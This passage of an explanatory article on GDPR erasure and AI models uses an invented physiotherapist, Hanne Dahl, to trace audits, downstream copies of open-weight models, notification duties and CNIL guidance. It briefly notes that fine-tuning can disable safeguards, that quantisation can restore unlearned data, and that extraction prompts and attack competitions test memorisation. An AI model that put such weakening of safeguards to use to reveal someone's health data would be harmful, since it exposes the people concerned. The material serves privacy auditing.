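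The result would hold only for the prompts, languages, model version and settings tested. Since depression is common, the auditor should also ask about invented physiotherapists from other Danish towns. If the chatbot attributes depression to Dahl no more often than to them, the test has detected no effect of her name. This comparison is a partial substitute for the missing reference model, and a company can do it without retraining. It works less well for facts that make the invented people implausible, such as a quarrel reported in a newspaper.

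A company could also prepare for audits before it trains a model. It could write posts by a few hundred invented people and add the posts of a randomly chosen half to the corpus. After training, it would run its unlearning procedure on some of the included people and ask an auditor to compare them with the people left out. This would measure the actual false positive rate of membership tests and show how the procedure performs on knowledge from general training. Researchers already use planted examples on a smaller scale. But this method measures the procedure's average performance on invented people, and the procedure might still handle Dahl's post badly.

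No auditor could certify today that the weights of a frontier chatbot contain nothing about her, that no prompt will ever bring the information out, or that the model matches one trained without her post. Xu and colleagues would say that any untested condition leaves such a claim unsupported, and that seems the right rule for a regulator too. A certificate could still be useful if it stated which passages the company removed, which version of the model was tested, what resources an outsider would need for a reasonable chance of getting the model to reveal her illness, and which attacks the auditor did not try.

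Such a certificate should lapse when the company fine-tunes, compresses or replaces the model, and the auditor would then have to repeat the tests. Someone therefore has to keep the list of prompts, which names Dahl and describes her illness. She may prefer to hold it herself and hand it over for each audit.

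## What happens when the model has already been copied?

An audit certificate covers one version of one model. If the developer has published the weights, other people may be running copies and altered versions that the auditor never saw. Suppose the developer that trained on Hanne Dahl's forum post had uploaded its model to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, a year before she asked for erasure. Her data could have passed to several other people since then.

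### From the developer to an insurer's chatbot

The developer is the controller for the training and can do the most for Dahl. It can delete the post from the corpus, retrain the model or try unlearning, and upload a corrected version. It can see how many times people have downloaded the old version, but the download count doesn't identify them.

A student in Odense downloads the weights to a laptop for private projects. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so Dahl probably has no rights against the student. The student could delete the copy but has no reason to. *Open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the French authority CNIL, leaves open how far this exemption extends to volunteers on open-source projects.

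A software company in Lyon fine-tunes its copy on letters from clinics to improve the model's medical correspondence, and publishes the result. According to the CNIL's *Summary of contributions* (2024), an organisation that does this becomes the provider of the new version, with the same obligations as any other provider. The company can remove a letter and repeat the fine-tuning, but it cannot retrain the original model without Dahl's post because it never had the web corpus. It could try one of the unlearning methods that need only her name. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally disable a model's safeguards, so the Lyon version might discuss her illness where the original would have refused.

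A volunteer then compresses the Lyon model to four bits per weight, so that it fits on ordinary computers, and uploads that version too. The household exemption probably does not cover the volunteer, because the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* in 2003 that it does not apply to publishing personal data on the internet for anyone to see. The volunteer is therefore probably a controller with no procedure for handling erasure requests. Compression can also bring back information that unlearning suppressed, so the volunteer would have to retest even a corrected model from Lyon after compressing it.

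Finally, Dahl's insurer builds a customer service chatbot on the compressed version. An employee who types in Dahl's name might read about her depression. The insurer decides why and how the chatbot uses personal data, which makes it the controller for that use. It can filter the answers, edit any documents it has connected to the chatbot, or switch to another model.

The insurer knows it got its copy from the volunteer's page, the volunteer knows theirs came from the Lyon company, and the Lyon company knows its copy came from the developer. None of them necessarily knows who has downloaded its own version. If a version were anonymous under the EDPB's test, its holder would have duties only for the model's answers, not for its weights.

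### Models in the dark

Grasshoff and colleagues call derivatives of this kind "models in the dark", meaning models derived from another model without enough transparency or traceability for others to follow. Their paper reviews academic literature and regulators' guidance and includes no experiments, so it does not show how many such models exist or how many still contain anyone's data.

They conclude that many of the GDPR's requirements on correction and erasure cannot yet be met technically, and that researchers have largely neglected the supply chain. They cite earlier work showing that companies in such chains typically know nothing about participants more than one step away. The person making the request usually knows even less, and may send it to the wrong place. If Dahl writes to the insurer, her data stays in every model further up the chain, and if she writes to the developer instead,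 the insurer's chatbot does not change.

The CNIL has built a tool, Genmod, that deals with part of this problem. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) describes the plan to download Hugging Face's public database and draw a family tree of its models. If a model is trained on data about a person, its derivatives, and their derivatives in turn, are likely to contain those data too. The CNIL released Genmod in November 2025 and a faster version in August 2026. A search for all of a model's ancestors and descendants takes about 20 seconds, and the underlying data are updated weekly.

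Genmod would give Dahl a list of models worth testing, if their publishers had disclosed the parentage. It could not show that any of them had kept her post. It draws only on Hugging Face, so it would miss the copies on the student's laptop and the insurer's server.

Dahl could also use her right of access to trace the model back to its developer. The CNIL tells controllers that did not design their model to disclose its origin and recipients when they answer an access request. She could therefore ask the insurer, then the volunteer, then the Lyon company, and reach the developer after three requests. Each of them has a month to reply. Tracing copies down from the developer is much harder, because each party can name only the recipients it knows.

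### Whom does the developer have to tell?

Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three cases, depending on how the developer distributes the model:

- The developer keeps the weights and offers the model as a service. It has to change the model in only one place.
- It gives the weights to selected recipients. Under Article 19, it must tell each of them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. If Dahl asks who they are, it must tell her.
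- It publishes the weights. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made personal data public and has to erase them must take "reasonable steps, including technical measures" to inform other controllers that are processing the data. It must tell them that the person has asked them to erase any links to the data and any copies. What is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

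The legislators presumably had web pages in mind when they wrote Article 17(2). But if anyone who downloads a model can extract information about Dahl's illness from it, the developer seems to have made that information public, although it could object that it published a file of numbers and that nobody will see the illness without asking the right question.

Even so, Article 17(2) requires the developer only to pass on the request, not to make sure that anyone acts on it. The developer need not tell the student, who is not a controller. Grasshoff and colleagues add that there is no comparable duty for corrections, so if the published model falsely states that Dahl lost her licence, she should ask for erasure as well as correction.

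The Court of Justice applied these duties to a chain of companies in *Proximus*. A Belgian subscriber wanted his details removed from telephone directories, and the directory publisher had passed them on to others. The Court held that when someone withdraws consent, a controller must tell both the companies that supplied the data and those that received it, and must take reasonable steps to inform search engines of the erasure request (Court of Justice of the EU's *The controller of personal data is required to take reasonable steps* (2022)). Those who receive the notice must forward it to anyone they have given the data to, as the legal site datenrecht.ch explains.

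If the same rule applied to models, nobody would need to know the whole chain. The developer would tell the Lyon company, which would tell the volunteer, who would tell the insurer. But the directory companies in *Proximus* relied on a single consent, whereas model developers mostly rely on legitimate interest, so a court might not require them to forward notices. The notices would also stop at the first party that had kept no record of who downloaded its version.

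Before releasing a model, a developer can set up ways to pass erasure requests on to the people who download it. The CNIL suggests a licence clause that obliges users to take these requests into account, and a channel for telling them about updates. It also suggests asking for users' contact details, as Meta does for its Llama models on Hugging Face, although it concedes that this is contrary to the spirit of open source. These steps take little effort, so a developer that skipped them should find it difficult to argue later that it had no reasonable way of reaching users.

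If the developer writes in a public notice that the old version reveals Hanne Dahl's depression, it publishes her illness again and tells people where to find more. If it writes only that a new version replaces the old one, the insurer will not know to check its filter and connected documents too. The sensible compromise is to post an anonymous public notice and give her name, in confidence, only to companies that need it.

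### Could the developer send everyone an update?

Grasshoff and colleagues consider building an update mechanism into published models, so that users would receive corrected versions much as they receive software updates. They name bandwidth as one obstacle, since models are many gigabytes in size and Llama alone has had over a billion downloads. A model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending it to a million active users would take 16 petabytes. That is a lot of traffic, but it looks manageable, because a billion downloads is a thousand times as many copies.

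Enforcement is the more serious obstacle, because someone who runs a model on their own machine can switch off the updates. Updating the original also does not change the models derived from it. The Lyon company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected version, the volunteer would have to compress the result, and the insurer would have to install it. A model merged from several others may need corrections to more than one of its ancestors.

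Updates can also expose the person they are supposed to protect, because anyone who kept the old model can compare it with the new one. Combining many erasure requests into one update would reduce that risk, but Dahl would have to wait for it.

Grasshoff and colleagues also propose a standard procedure for deciding who in the chain should carry out an erasure, which need not be the developer. If the developer had gone out of business, for example, the Lyon company might be best placed to unlearn the post and pass on its version. This seems worth pursuing, but they leave the design of the procedure to future work and do not say who could compel a company to take part.

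### What must a company check before deploying someone else's model?

The insurer did not choose the training data, but it still has to show that its own use of the model is lawful. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 covers cases where a developer trained a model unlawfully and another company deploys it with the personal data still inside. The EDPB wants authorities to ask whether the deploying company made an appropriate assessment beforehand. The assessment should cover the source of the data, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court had found that the developer infringed the GDPR. How thorough it must be depends on the risks to the people whose data the developer used.

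The provider of a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must draw up a declaration of conformity, which includes a statement that the system complies with data protection law. An authority can take the declaration into account, but because it is the provider's own statement, it does not settle whether the system complies.

If the insurer relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training also counts in the balancing test. The EDPB mentions the severity of the infringement, and whether the developer built in filters or access limits that the deploying company cannot circumvent. A developer can easily enforce such limits on a hosted model, but doing so is nearly impossible with an open-weight one, because the company has the file and can remove them. The insurer can add its own filter, which would reduce the harm to Dahl, but it could also switch that filter off.

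These checks would probably turn up little at present. The Court of Rome annulled the finding against OpenAI, and the Irish case against X ended without a ruling on its training, so a company searching for adverse decisions could easily find none. Checking the data's source is also hard if the documentation is poor. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on the origins of training data, concludes that nobody can trace data flows through opaque systems. The insurer in this example would have to start from a volunteer's download page.

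An adverse finding would change the insurer's position considerably. Dahl could demand erasure on the ground that the processing was unlawful. The developer might then have to notify the insurer under Article 19, after which the insurer could hardly claim ignorance.

When the insurer receives Dahl's own request, it has to deal with the parts of the system it controls. The CNIL says whoever connected a collection of documents to the chatbot must answer requests about it, and a model's provider should give companies that deploy the model a way to filter its outputs. The insurer cannot retrain the model, but it can choose a different one, so it cannot cite the cost of retraining so easily. It would have to test the replacement for the same information.

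It is less clear how the rest of the responsibility is divided between provider and deployer. The CNIL planned recommendations on this for the second half of 2025, and in January 2026 it promised a guidance sheet "soon". The subject was still on its 2026 agenda, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*. The CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* page lists no such sheet among its publications from 27 May to 3 December 2026.

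### Hosted or open-weight?

If Dahl's data are in a hosted model, the provider can add a filter this week, replace the model when a better one is ready, and withdraw it if an authority orders that. Each measure applies to every user at once, including companies that access the model over the internet to run their own services. The provider still has to be willing to act, and Dahl has to trust its account of what it did.

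The developer of an open-weight model can take down the official page and upload a corrected file, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Authorities face the same limit, as the measures against DeepSeek's app showed. Derivatives also appear quickly. The CNIL notes that Stanford researchers published Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA model, two weeks after LLaMA's release, and that another, Vicuna, followed a week later. When Vicuna appeared, a developer that had received an erasure request on LLaMA's release day would still have had more than a week to answer it.

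There is still a good privacy argument for open release, because someone who can run a model on their own computer does not have to send anything to its provider. If Dahl had used a local model to help write the letter about her treatment, the provider would have had no chat to delete, no log for an American court to preserve and no letter to train on. The same goes for the patient who pasted in one of her emails.

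Outsiders can also examine open weights. The CNIL points out that this lets them check whether a model has memorised personal data and compare models before choosing one, and that it could help regulators, who do not get such access by default under the AI Act. Researchers could calculate how much of Harry Potter each Llama model had memorised only because Meta had published the weights.

However, a full audit requires more than the weights. The CNIL would like developers to publish the training data too where possible, but that would make Dahl's post public again. The CNIL suggests alternatives, such as statistics about the data or a representative sample that the developer has checked for personal information. She could not learn from either whether her post was in the training data.

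The CNIL nonetheless thinks that openness should count in favour of a developer relying on legitimate interest, as long as there are safeguards (*The legal basis of legitimate interests*, 2024). It is reasonable to count the benefits to users and researchers, but they should not make up for Dahl's loss of control over her data. The people who gain from local models are mostly not the people whose data the models contain, and someone in her position never had a choice about the release.

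The safeguards that help Dahl most therefore come before publication. The CNIL suggests running automated prompts about people in the training data, such as the beginning of a sentence about where someone lives, to see whether the model completes them correctly. It also suggests holding a competition in which outsiders attack the model. A developer could also offer the model only as a hosted service for the first few months, collect erasure requests, and correct the weights before publishing them. This would help Dahl only if she learned about the model during that period.
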